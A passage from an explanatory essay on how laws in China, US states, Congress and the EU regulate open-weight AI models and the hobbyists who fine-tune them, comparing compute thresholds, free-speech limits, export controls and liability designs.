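Chinese rules from 2017 make the creator and managers of a chat group responsible for running it lawfully, and require platforms to verify members' real identities. The cybersecurity law also forbids giving technical support to someone known to be attacking computers. Identity checks make other laws easier to enforce, but they also link every question a beginner asks to his real identity. The volunteer who started the group is responsible for political remarks made in it as well as hacking advice.

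### Whom the frontier laws leave out

Several American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to anyone who has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These developers have to publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

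Hobbyists have no reason to fear the AI laws in California, New York or Illinois. California's threshold is about 200 million times the compute used in the student's fine-tuning, and about 140 times the compute used to train the base model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws requiring transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

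People worried about open models have more reason to find these computing thresholds inadequate. DeepSeek's V3, a leading open-weight model when it came out in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, training it took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of Europe's. A developer that trains efficiently can therefore produce a very capable model without reaching either threshold. Rules based on testing what a model can do would avoid this problem, but a developer can calculate its computing budget before training starts and can't know the test results until later.

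Congress is now considering stronger rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones:

| Proposal | How it would work |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, and liability for a model's unintended actions against other people |
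| MONITOR Act | A licence for each advanced model before release, with testing by independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | Testing by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. All three apply to advanced models, so the recipe student could continue as before. For open-weight models, the power to block a release would be much more useful than an emergency order to halt a model that is already public.

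The SAFE draft has two weaknesses here. First, most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by much less than that on hacking tasks. At that pace, open models will overtake today's best closed ones long before the tests begin. Second, if a stranger alters an open model and the altered version attacks someone, the draft's liability rule would leave a court to decide whether the developer is the company that trained the model or the stranger. A hobbyist who counted as the developer could be sued over a weekend project.

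Other proposals would encourage open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a *safe harbour* for open weights, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet set conditions. If those conditions included testing a model before release, the safe harbour would give developers an incentive to test without requiring them to.

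Industry is still lobbying against restrictions, as it did in its July letter. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Why teaching and published code are hard to regulate

In the United States, the First Amendment strongly protects general instruction even when some listeners will misuse it, so a government could hardly ban a video on fine-tuning. The exceptions depend on what the teacher intends or knows. Federal law forbids teaching someone to make a bomb if the teacher intends the lesson for a violent crime or knows that the student is planning one. In 1997 an appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for hired killers, but the publisher had conceded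 for the purposes of the case that it meant to help murderers, which few tutorial makers would do.

Courts have extended some of this protection to programs. In 2000 an appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The next year another court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, reasoning that the government could regulate what the program did even though the code was also speech. Model weights look more like the DVD program, because people run them but can't read them. A rule aimed at what a model does is therefore more likely to survive a court challenge than a rule against explaining how to train it.

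European law balances these interests more openly. The July 2026 regulation acknowledges that its bans interfere with freedom of expression, and justifies them on the grounds that they cover only realistic, nonconsensual images of identifiable people. Such narrow bans are easier to justify than a ban on lessons or general tools would be.

American export controls also generally don't apply to published technology and software that anyone can freely obtain. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

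Oddly, the models a company controls most tightly are also the easiest for a government to restrict. The 2026 export restriction on Anthropic rested on existing law and covered only foreign users of its newest closed models, but the company suspended the models for everyone to be sure of complying, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The order worked because Anthropic controlled access. The government has no comparable way to stop a foreigner from using a file that is already public.

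Even a clear law is hard to enforce when uploaders are anonymous or live in other countries. Suppose 100 people upload models that are illegal where the victims live. If police can identify 60 of them, 30 of those live in countries that will cooperate, and prosecutors can prove intent against half of those 30, then 15 people will face trial. Those trials may deter others, but most of the 100 will at worst have their accounts deleted.

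Governments can support teaching much more easily than they can restrict it. The original AI Act required companies to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. The 2026 amendments require companies only to take measures to support that learning, because lawmakers found the old duty too heavy for small firms. The amendments also require the Commission and member states to help, including by publishing practical examples. The companies' duty doesn't help a self-taught developer with no employer, but he could use free examples if they covered what he was building.

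### Intent, hosts and first releasers

Lawmakers can punish people who mean harm, put duties on the sites that host models, or put duties on the company that first releases one. These approaches differ in whom they cover and how much they burden beginners.

| Legal design | Whom it reaches | Cost to beginners | Ease of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for intent | Anyone who makes, shares or uses a model for a forbidden purpose | Almost none | Poor when the person is anonymous or abroad |
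| Duties on hosts | Everyone who publishes or downloads through the main sites | Some wrongful removals, and paperwork for volunteers who run forums | Good for large sites, poor for archives that ignore the law |
| Duties on the first releaser | The few companies that train powerful models, and indirectly everyone who adapts them | Later releases, and perhaps fewer | Good before publication, poor afterwards or against a foreign company with nothing to lose |

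Liability based on intent suits models built to generate child abuse images, because the training images often make that purpose obvious. It does little about carelessness, or about models for hacking that honest researchers also use.

Duties on whoever first releases a model work much better against hacking, because one test can inform a decision that affects every later copy. But many of the strongest open models come from China. The EU applies its model rules to any company that supplies the European market, wherever it is based, which gives the EU some influence over a firm such as Alibaba that wants European customers. It would have little influence over a laboratory that posted its weights and sold nothing in Europe. These duties also can't prevent someone from later making a harmful adapter for an ordinary image model.

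The maker of that adapter may be anonymous, use far less compute than the threshold, and fall outside a ban that covers only complete systems. The hosting site is then the only party the victim can easily reach. A legislature could help her by extending the 48-hour rule for intimate images to models built to produce such images of a particular person. This would not affect the recipe student. The extended rule would need an appeal process and a penalty for false reports, since a politician might otherwise use it against satire.
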